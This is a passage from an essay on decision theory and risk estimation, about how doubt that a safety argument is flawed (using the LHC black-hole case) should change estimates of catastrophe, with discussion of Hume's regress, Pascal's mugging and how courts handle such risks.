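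(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of the corrected figure but a hundred times the team's estimate. Ord and colleagues conclude that even serious doubt about their method should not change the estimate it gives by more than a factor of ten.

The factor of ten comes from choosing 90% as the level of doubt. At 99% doubt the average is about 10⁻⁸, and at 99.9% it is 2 × 10⁻⁹. So a reader has to be almost certain that the method is wrong to return to roughly the team's figure.

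This part of the reply holds no matter how the method fails. A 10% chance that the method is right contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷, to the average. The other 90% cannot contribute less than zero, so the average cannot fall below 10⁻⁷.

Nothing similar limits how far the estimate can rise. Ord and colleagues assume that if their method is wrong, the team's figure is right. But the reader may have the right formula and the wrong inputs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he should have put the risk if flawed at one in ten instead of one in a thousand. The corrected figure would then be about 10⁻⁴, and the average becomes

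(0.9 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A 10% doubt has raised the estimate elevenfold, whereas a 90% doubt in the other direction lowered it only tenfold.

The reply also uses an average to defend a method of averaging, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects averaging. Ord and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself had a flaw, which would be "very big news". That is a fair defence of the formula, but not of the numbers a reader puts into it. A critic who refuses to average still has to account for the doubt, because ignoring it has the same effect as setting it to zero.

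The 2008 preprint contains a small mistake in its answer to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. It states that when P(X | A) is extremely low, practically any value of P(X | A) will be higher, but the second P(X | A) should be P(X | ¬A). Three authors writing about unnoticed mistakes missed this one, though it is harmless because the context makes the point clear and the algebra supports it.

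### Hume's regress

A reader who doubts the safety argument, and then doubts their own assessment of it, may wonder where to stop doubting. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that reason gives no grounds for stopping at any point.

Hume argues in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that people make mistakes even when they apply rules as certain as those of arithmetic. No mathematician fully trusts a proof when he first finds it. He becomes more confident each time he checks it, and more confident still when his friends and then other scholars approve it. Merchants lay out their accounts to guard against errors rather than rely only on their bookkeepers' skill. Hume concludes that we should adjust our confidence in each new judgment for how often our reasoning has been wrong in the past.

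So far, this is close to the correction for flawed arguments. But our judgement of our own reliability is also fallible, so Hume says we must adjust for that too, then for possible error in the adjustment, and so on without end. He claims that each step weakens the original belief, even when the new judgement is favourable, because that judgement is itself only probable. He concludes that reason left to itself would destroy every belief, since nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions.

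Hume didn't accept this conclusion, and thought that nobody ever sincerely had. But he found no error in the reasoning, and used psychology to explain why beliefs survive it. After the first or second judgement, he says, the thinking becomes strained and has little effect on us. We go on believing things because nature compels us to, just as it compels us to breathe.

Hume also rejected the objection that an argument against reason must use reason and so defeats itself. He replied that the sceptic's argument depends on reason for its authority, so the two weaken together until neither has any authority left. Similarly, applying the correction to itself weakens it but does not restore full trust in the safety argument, so a reader with 90% doubt about the correction ends up at 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁹.

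### What the regress does to a number

Let p₀ be the reader's probability before he considers any doubts, and let r be the value he falls back on if his judgement turns out to be worthless. If his doubt about the first judgement is ε₁, his new probability is

p₁ = (1 − ε₁) p₀ + ε₁ r = r + (p₀ − r)(1 − ε₁)

A second doubt, ε₂, does the same to p₁. It leaves a fraction 1 − ε₂ of the remaining distance from r. After n doubts, the probability is

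pₙ = r + (p₀ − r)(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ)

If every doubt is the same size, the product shrinks towards zero and the probability moves all the way to r. If the doubts shrink fast enough, the product settles at a value above zero. The product is always at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts, so doubts that add up to 2% can move the probability at most 2% of the way to r.

The table applies this to the team's report, with p₀ at 10⁻⁹, r at 10⁻³ and a first doubt of one in a thousand.

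| Levels of doubt | Every doubt is 1 in 1,000 | Each doubt is a tenth of the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| 2 | 2.0 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 632 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| Without end | 1,000 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

If the reader's doubt stays the same each time the correction is applied, he ends up with the estimate he would have had without the team's report, but if his doubt shrinks rapidly, the first correction accounts for nearly all of the total change.

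The doubts have to shrink quickly, though. If they are 1/101, 1/102, 1/103 and so on, the product after n levels is 100/(100 + n), which is one half after 100 levels and approaches zero as n grows.

When Hume wrote that the original probability would be reduced to nothing, he meant indifference, or 50% in modern terms, not certainty that the belief is false. Millican (2018) shows this in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. Hume measured evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and dividing by the total, so equal numbers of each give zero. For an ordinary yes-or-no question, Hume's regress therefore corresponds to an r of one half.

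### Replies to Hume

One can correctly reply that Hume never showed that the doubts stay large enough to destroy a belief, but that doesn't mean they shrink. People may well be worse at judging their own judgement than at judging a calculation, in which case the doubts could grow for the first few levels.

A better reply is that a mistake at a high level does not usually require the reader to go all the way back to r. If he has misjudged how often arguments like the team's are flawed, he should use a different flaw probability, but their argument may still be good.

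Suppose his flaw probability should be one in a thousand if he is a good judge of such arguments, and one in a hundred if he is a bad one. He believes he is a good judge, but he doubts that belief, then doubts his assessment of the belief, and so on. At each level, a judgement has a 95% chance of being right if the judgement above it is right, and a 60% chance if the judgement above it is wrong. If x is the chance that the higher judgement is right, the chance for the one below is

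0.95x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.6 + 0.35x

If he has no doubts about himself, the residual risk is 1 in a million. Adding one level of doubt raises it to 1.45 in a million, a second level to 1.61 and a third to 1.66. However many levels he adds, it stays below 1.70. The doubts are equally strong at every level, but each new one has only 35% of the effect of the one before, because it affects the estimate through all the levels in between.

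Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, objected to the claim that even a favourable judgement must weaken belief. Suppose a man solves a quadratic equation, expects to be right 95% of the time, and then finds from his records that he has been right 97% of the time. This should make him more confident in his answer, even though the records are not perfectly reliable. Millican thinks the objection shows that Hume's argument is incomplete but does not yet refute it. Much depends on whether repeated checking is like passing a message down a line of people or like hearing from separate witnesses. Each extra messenger makes the message less trustworthy, but each extra witness who reports the same event usually makes it more probable, even if that witness is only 51% likely to tell the truth. Hume seems to have assumed, without arguing for it, that checking is like passing a message.

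The levels can also be folded into a single probability. Suppose the reader isn't sure how often arguments like the team's are flawed. He gives a 60% chance to a rate of one in 10,000, a 30% chance to one in 1,000 and a 10% chance to one in 100. His flaw probability is the average:

(0.6 × 0.0001) + (0.3 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00136

He uses this number once. It already includes his uncertainty about the rate, so he has no reason to deduct anything more for that uncertainty. If he also doubts the 60%, 30% and 10%, he can average over alternative values for them, which again gives a single number.

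*Advancing Certainty* similarly argues that a model has to include the probability that it is wrong. It adds that anyone who expects to change their mind later should do so now. This is a strong objection to Hume. If the reader knew that his next review was bound to lower his confidence, he should lower it beforehand, and the review would then give him no reason to lower it further. A real review might raise or lower his confidence, and the probability-weighted average of the possible results should equal his current confidence.

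### Whether reason requires another level

Hume's defenders say that stopping would be arbitrary. Millican quotes one of them, Ted Morris, who calls it "sheer dogmatism" to assess one's judgement once and then refuse to assess that assessment. Millican answers that reason never required an endless series of assessments, and he works through the quadratic equation to show why.

The man will lose $1,000 if his solution is wrong, and someone offers to insure him. Now he has a reason to look at his record. If he has been right 95% of the time, he should pay up to $50 for the insurance. If he then doubts the 95%, it is more sensible to recount his record than to reflect on his general ability to count.

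A third level would help only if he had information about it. For example, if he had estimated his reliability many times before and later learned that he was always three percentage points too optimistic, he should use 92% and pay up to $80. He would still keep his solution to the equation, since no other answer is nearly as likely. At the fourth level he would have no record to consult, and Millican finds it hard even to describe what would be assessed there.

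Reflection can also do harm. A chess player who worries during a game about his past endgames will probably play the current one worse. We therefore have to learn from experience whether another level of reflection improves a judgement, and Hume's own principles required him to look at how well it works. He left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suggests that Hume had noticed the problem, perhaps when he tried to find an example.

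For a safety argument, the evidence runs out at about the same level. There is some record of how often published arguments are flawed, much less evidence about how well readers judge the probability of a flaw, and practically none about how well they judge their own skill at this. Readers can average over the flaw rates they find plausible and stop there. New evidence about their judgement would still change the estimate, so stopping there isn't dogmatic.

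### Probability for people who can miscalculate

Combining every doubt into one probability assumes that the reader can combine them correctly. Standard probability theory makes the much stronger assumption that the reader is logically omniscient and so never makes a logical or mathematical mistake.

This requirement follows from coherence. A person's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets he considers fair would lose him money in every possible state of the world. Suppose he gives a 50% probability to the claim that 1,159 is prime, and pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. He is certain to lose his 50 cents, because 1,159 is 19 × 61 in every possible state of the world. To be coherent, he must give the claim a probability of zero, even if he hasn't found the factors.

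Standard probability theory allows only the probabilities 0 and 1 for a mathematical claim, such as the claim that a set of equations implies a risk below one in a billion. Under this theory, a reader who is 99.7% sure that a calculation is correct is incoherent. A flaw probability that includes arithmetic mistakes therefore seems to break the axioms from which Ord and colleagues derive their formula.

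*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, reprinted from 1967) describes someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability would require him to work out the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed that a person should have to be certain of a logical truth only when he knows that it is one. Until the bettor works out the digit, all ten are possible as far as he knows, and he can give each a probability of one in ten.

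The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), approached the problem through the history of science. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in general relativity because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, but Einstein had only just learned that his theory implied it. The standard Bayesian theory assumes a perfect logician, who would have known this as soon as he wrote down general relativity, so it cannot account for one of the most famous confirmations in physics. Garber also finds it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million, since nobody would call them irrational for not knowing the number of books in the Library of Congress.

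Garber worries that making coherence depend on what a person knows would lose much of the useful mathematics. He prefers to change what the probabilities are about. A reasoner sets up a small language for the problem at hand, rather than one that covers everything science could ever express. In that language, "the theory implies the result" is a single sentence with no internal structure. Like "it rained yesterday", it may be true or false, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1.

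A safety argument needs three such sentences:

- H: the theory and model are adequate.
- E: H implies that the experiment is safe.
- S: the experiment is safe.

Each can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. Treating E as a mere label would allow H and E to be true while S was false, and then E would not mean "implies". Garber therefore adds a condition:

P(H and E and S) = P(H and E)

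This gives a probability of zero to the case where H and E are true and S is false. He proves that a person can satisfy this condition and still be uncertain about logic, giving every sentence of the form "A implies B" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a plain tautology and B a plain contradiction.

Suppose the reader is 99% sure of H and 99.7% sure of E, and treats them as independent. The chance that both are true is then 98.7%. Since the experiment is safe whenever both are true, the probability of danger is at most 1.3%, and all of it comes from cases in which the theory, the model or the calculation is wrong. This is the usual ceiling on the risk, extended to include arithmetic mistakes. If a second team then establishes that the calculation is right, the reader can update on E as on any other evidence, and the ceiling falls to 1%.

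So the formula can cover miscalculation, but the theorem only permits intermediate probabilities and doesn't help anyone choose them. The small language also omits logical connections unless someone writes them in. A reader could be 99% sure that 1,159 is prime and 99% sure that it equals 19 × 61 without violating Garber's condition, unless someone had added a sentence connecting the two. The reader still has to get the small language's logic right, along with the arithmetic that combines its probabilities. If someone multiplies 99% by 99.7% and gets 89.7%, his own probabilities don't cover that mistake, and the practical remedy is to have somebody else redo the multiplication.

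## When a residual risk should change a decision

Whether to act on a residual risk of one in a million depends on how much harm the event would do. Ord and colleagues write that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further consideration, whereas the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

### Expected loss and the LHC

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. An added one-in-a-million chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of 30 cents, while the same added chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Checking a safety argument may take experts months. That much work may be well justified to save 1,000 lives, but not to save 30 cents.

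Ord and colleagues use expected loss to work out how small the residual risk from the LHC would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill the 6.5 billion people alive when they wrote. It would also prevent all future generations, but they leave that loss out of the sum, so 6.5 billion deaths is a minimum. Let l be the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept for the sake of running the collider. Then

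6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l

The overall estimate cannot fall below the residual risk, so the residual risk has to satisfy the same limit:

P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) ≤ l / (6.5 × 10⁹)

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the residual risk must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 6.5 million. Ord and colleagues then assume, in the collider's favor, a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, although they think it bold to go much below one in 1,000. Dividing 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁴ shows that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%.

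The table gives the highest acceptable risk if flawed for other limits and flaw probabilities.

| Limit on expected deaths | Flaw probability 1 in 10,000 | Flaw probability 1 in 1,000 | Flaw probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 650 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 65 million |

Ord and colleagues stressed that their numbers were illustrations. But they could not find a plausible combination that met the limit without a substantial argument to support it, and they concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final safety assessment. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to estimate the missing numbers, since the work needs expertise beyond theoretical physics.

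### What a defender of the collider can dispute

The risk if the argument is flawed is the easiest number to dispute. It could be far below 0.15% if most errors in the theory that would undermine the safety argument would also mean that no black holes form. In an earlier invented example, it was one in 10,000. At that value, even a flaw probability of one in 1,000 gives a residual risk of one in ten million, or 650 expected deaths, which is within the limit. So the kind of argument that Ord and colleagues asked for may well exist, though someone would have to defend its numbers.

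A defender can also dispute the limit, since there is no agreement on 1,000 expected deaths or any other figure. Kent found that physicists had hardly considered how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He converted the strangelet bounds for RHIC into expected deaths, using a population of six billion. The main supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Moon allows 60,000. He then compared these with official policy on radiation hazards. He calculates that the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to be consistent with that policy, even for someone who tolerates risk well and places no value on future lives. This is about one expected death every 170,000 years.

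Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. That threshold is three billion times Kent's own annual limit. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the calculations, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton made the figure up and that it was far too large. Kent still takes it as evidence of the risk Compton would have accepted in wartime.

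Kent's limit is so strict that a safety argument could hardly ever meet it on its own. If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed would have to be below 10⁻¹² per year, so only a hazard that was extremely unlikely before the argument was made would pass. On the other hand, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths may be too loose if many projects each reach it. A thousand such projects would together have about a one-in-6,500 chance of ending the world.

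Some people judge a risk by its expected loss, and others are more averse to risk than that. Ord and colleagues hope to avoid this dispute by relying on a premise both groups accept, that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. Some philosophers would reject this premise because they think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

### Benefits and future generations

A fair decision has to include the experiment's benefits. Johnson reports that particle physicists generally concede that their field produces no return as an investment. This concession makes their case harder to attack, because a critic cannot show that the costs exceed a benefit nobody has measured.

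Particle physics has had practical benefits, including the World Wide Web and proton therapy for cancer. If research at the LHC could be expected to save 2,000 lives, that would outweigh a residual risk of 1,000 expected deaths. But only benefits that depend on running the collider count. The web would exist without it, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the web while CERN was still planning the collider.

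Counting future generations makes the limit much stricter. Suppose a trillion people will live after us if no catastrophe prevents it. A limit of 1,000 expected lives lost then requires a residual risk below one in a billion. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 100,000. The speed of the disaster also matters. According to Johnson, the 2008 safety paper implies that with just one extra dimension of space, a stable black hole might take only 300,000 years to consume the Earth. Nobody alive today would die in that disaster, so someone who gives no weight to future people could ignore it.

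Counting future people can also increase the benefits. Stephen Hawking called the LHC "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". Suppose he was right, and running the collider would lower the chance of extinction from other causes by r. If the residual risk is s and N people stand to live in the future, the expected gain is

N × (r − s)

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on N, so anyone who defends the collider on Hawking's grounds has to show that r is larger than s. The argument for r may be flawed too.

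### Does this forbid dropping a pencil?

No argument can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If a tiny residual risk is enough reason not to run a collider, it may seem that we should never drop a pencil, or do anything else.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so. The two expected losses cancel. More generally, a choice should depend on the difference it makes:

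change in expected loss = loss × [P(X | act) − P(X | do not act)]

The residual risk of an action should be compared with the risk of not acting. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting the Earth. Engineers can deflect it, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that their calculations are wrong and the mission causes an impact. That risk, judged alone, exceeds the limit that Ord and colleagues used for the LHC. But the engineers should still launch, because doing nothing is 100 times as dangerous.

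The reply gets weaker when the loss is enormous. If 10³⁰ future people are at stake, the probability of losing them if we drop the pencil has to match the probability if we hold on to it extremely closely, because a difference of 10⁻²⁵ would be worth 100,000 lives. The best defence is that the difference is equally likely to favour either action, so the expected difference is still zero. That works only if we have no evidence about which action it favours.

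It also doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be before the losses stop cancelling. The pencil and the collider are easy cases, but a new industrial chemical is harder to classify. Because people ask what new things might do, they can usually think of a way for the chemical to cause a disaster more easily than a way for its absence to cause one. The chemical may then look dangerous on balance only because nobody looked for the dangers of doing without it.

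The reply is not very reassuring for the LHC, because critics had described how running the collider could destroy the Earth, and nobody had described a comparable danger from leaving it idle.

### Pascal's mugging

A stranger stops you in a dark alley and says that he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you give his claim even a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which matters far more than your wallet. If you hesitate, he can threaten a trillion trillion people instead. Philosophers call this problem, where a tiny probability of a vast outcome dictates the choice, Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a story by Nick Bostrom in which Pascal gives up his wallet for a minute chance of a vast reward.

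Refusing to let tiny probabilities matter has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

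One timid policy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Thorstad (2025) reports in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed a threshold of around 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The choice matters for safety reports because Condorcet's threshold would dismiss a residual risk of one in a million, while Monton's would keep even a risk of one in a billion.

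The higher thresholds seem too high. Thorstad quotes Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up an activity. Suppose a project runs for 100 days with a risk of one in ten million each day. Someone following Borel's rule would ignore each day's risk but not the risk of the whole project, which is one in 100,000.

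A less drastic answer is to examine the evidence behind the probability. The mugger can raise his threat from a trillion people to a trillion trillion without offering any more evidence, and the larger threat is harder to believe because it requires stronger magic. If your credence falls at least as fast as the threatened loss grows, the expected loss stops growing, though the axioms of probability don't guarantee that your credence will fall that fast. You could equally well imagine a second stranger who kills the same number of people if you do pay.

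When a residual risk is based on a mechanism, such as a black hole, the number of people on Earth limits the immediate loss, whatever a critic says. The probability depends on claims about physics that people can investigate, for example by looking for old white dwarfs, and what they find could raise or lower the estimated danger.

Defenders of the LHC sometimes blurred this difference. In quantum mechanics, almost anything has a non-zero probability, and Johnson reports that one physicist told *The New York Times* there was a minuscule chance the collider would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man. The critics feared black holes that some current theories allowed the LHC to make, not absurd events that are merely possible in quantum mechanics. He compares the physicist's remark to answering the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer by pointing out that, in quantum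 mechanics, a cigarette might turn into a stick of dynamite.

Having a mechanism does not completely remove the problem. If we count 10³⁰ future people, a mechanism with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ still means ten billion expected deaths, and no one can reliably judge whether the probability should be 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰.

### Chappell and Thorstad on small chances of high stakes

Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) extends the reasoning of Ord and colleagues from safety reports to models of the far future. Suppose that one model deserves 99% credence and implies that a policy would save 100 lives, while another deserves 1% and implies that it would save a billion. The expected number of lives saved is about ten million, nearly all of it from the second model. Raising our credence in the first model to 99.9% would still leave about a million. Chappell concludes that we cannot show that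 the expected stakes are low by relying on a single low-stakes model, however credible it is. We would have to show that the high-stakes models are vanishingly unlikely, or that equally large stakes on the other side cancel theirs.

Chappell mainly responds to David Thorstad's argument about the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for a very long time. If the risk stays high instead, preventing one extinction does less good, because the next threat will soon follow. Thorstad had argued that the hypothesis was probably false and that the arguments for it were inconclusive. Chappell replies that this isn't enough, since even a 1% chance that it is true could make preventing extinction enormously valuable.

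Thorstad objects to the 1% because he thinks that the hypothesis is implausible before anyone argues for it, and that nobody has provided enough evidence to change that. Assigning it a "nontrivial" probability anyway avoids the work of arguing for it. He illustrates the problem with an invented scenario, the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless detailed stories about the future and most exclude each other, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities.

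The versions of the time of perils that make the future most valuable are quite detailed. In these versions, extinction risk is often 10% to 20% this century, then falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stays low for a million years or longer. Thorstad also warns against repeatedly relying on a small chance that a claim is true. If a case needs three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and with twelve such claims the chance is 10⁻²⁴.

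In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell replies that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they think the evidence warrants it, and he dismisses Pascal's muggers on those grounds. But he finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols.

Whether a probability like 10⁻²⁰ seems overconfident depends on how the question is framed. A commenter on Chappell's post imagined a person who gives the time of perils a 10% chance. To have any real hope of a vast future, that person must think extinction extremely unlikely in most later centuries, which can sound just as overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection. The risk could fall gradually, to about 1/N in the Nth century, and it is reasonable to expect a low risk after surviving that long.

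The dispute matters for safety reports because it concerns who has to justify an estimate of the risk of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that it would be bold to put this risk below 0.15% for the LHC without a substantial argument. By Thorstad's reasoning, a specific and far-fetched disaster starts with a tiny probability, so anyone who wants to put it as high as 0.15% needs the argument. Chappell is right that a low internal estimate cannot settle the question, but Thorstad is right that a reader cannot choose one in a thousand just because it sounds modest. Critics of the LHC could cite published theories of how black holes might form, but they had much less evidence that the black holes would last.

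### A low bar for concern

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from artificial intelligence, but he thinks the principle holds for any hazard. Emergency rooms treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one is much worse. Similarly, someone who wants to set aside a possible global catastrophe needs to be much surer of their case than someone who wants to examine it.

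Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry thought the rate was about one in 100.

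The principle follows from expected loss. If a precaution costs C and removes a probability p of losing L, it is worth taking when

p > C / L

When the loss is a thousand times larger, a probability a thousand times smaller is enough to justify the same precaution. The formula also shows why a risk can be worth investigating without being large enough to justify banning the activity. Suppose the LHC has a residual risk of one in ten million, and we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, so that L is $8 × 10¹⁵. A $1 million review that removes just 1% of the risk saves $8 million in expectation, so it should go ahead. Cancelling the collider would remove all the risk, which is worth $800 million, but if cancelling wastes $10 billion, the collider should run. The case for running the collider is much less secure than the case for the review, because valuing each life at $10 million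 would bring the benefit of cancelling to $8 billion, and counting future generations would probably reverse the decision.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a rough ceiling on an acceptable risk to the species. With eight billion people at risk, that probability gives 800 expected deaths, close to the illustrative limit that Ord and colleagues used. But a plane crash kills perhaps 200 people, so by Price's own principle the ceiling should be far lower. Reducing the acceptable probability in proportion to the loss gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which happens to be close to Kent's annual limit.

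Price also considers whether his principle would let a mugger forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. He calls the worry reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to artificial intelligence, where experts claim probabilities that are far from tiny. Relying on expertise works well for *Challenger*, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, but it works less well when nearly all the experts want the experiment to go ahead.

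### Judges who cannot assess the science

Courts can stop an activity that endangers lives, so a judge may have to decide whether a residual risk is acceptable. Some American precedents are of little help. In 1946, a federal appeals court hearing a case about coal mining under a railway said that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would forbid trains as well as mines. In 1997, a court in Hawaii instead relied on estimated costs and probabilities when it refused to stop NASA from launching a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

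Johnson thinks that a judge could not use such estimates for the LHC. The safety argument relies partly on physics that the experiment itself might test, such as whether black holes evaporate, and a judge cannot wait for the results because getting them means taking the risk. CERN also avoided giving numbers. Its chief scientist told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. When a colleague praised the CERN theorist John Ellis for never using the word "probability" in a talk on safety, Ellis replied, "Absolutely." They understood that critics could multiply any stated probability, however small, by the loss of the Earth.

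Johnson instead proposes that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument, which they can do without understanding the physics. In an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he proposed looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. He later added the complexity of the argument, because bias would not make a physicist believe that 2 + 2 = 5 but can more easily affect a long argument that involves choosing many assumptions. For the LHC, he thinks that the complexity of the safety case and the career interests of the people who wrote it both count against accepting CERN's conclusion on trust.

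He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other subjects. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent" and thought physicists could safely ignore it. But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she argued that even unlikely events need attention if their effects are large enough, and that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. Randall noticed the tension herself and admitted that she did not quite know how to resolve it.

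These methods can help a judge estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed. They are much less useful for estimating the risk if the argument is flawed, since a physicist's wish to keep his job doesn't affect whether black holes evaporate. The comparison between subjects can also mislead. Financial crises happen every few decades and no collider has caused a catastrophe, so Randall had good reason to worry more about banks. A judge who examines the defenders' motives should examine the critics' motives just as closely.

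Judges have not yet had to apply any of this to the LHC. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no lawsuit against the collider had produced a ruling on its safety, and a federal court in Hawaii had dismissed one the year before for lack of jurisdiction. Kent recommends that society agree on acceptable limits in advance, and that people with no stake in an experiment help decide, well before it starts, whether it can meet them. Such people may be hard to find within particle physics. By CERN's count, half of the world's particle physicists do research there, and Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances.
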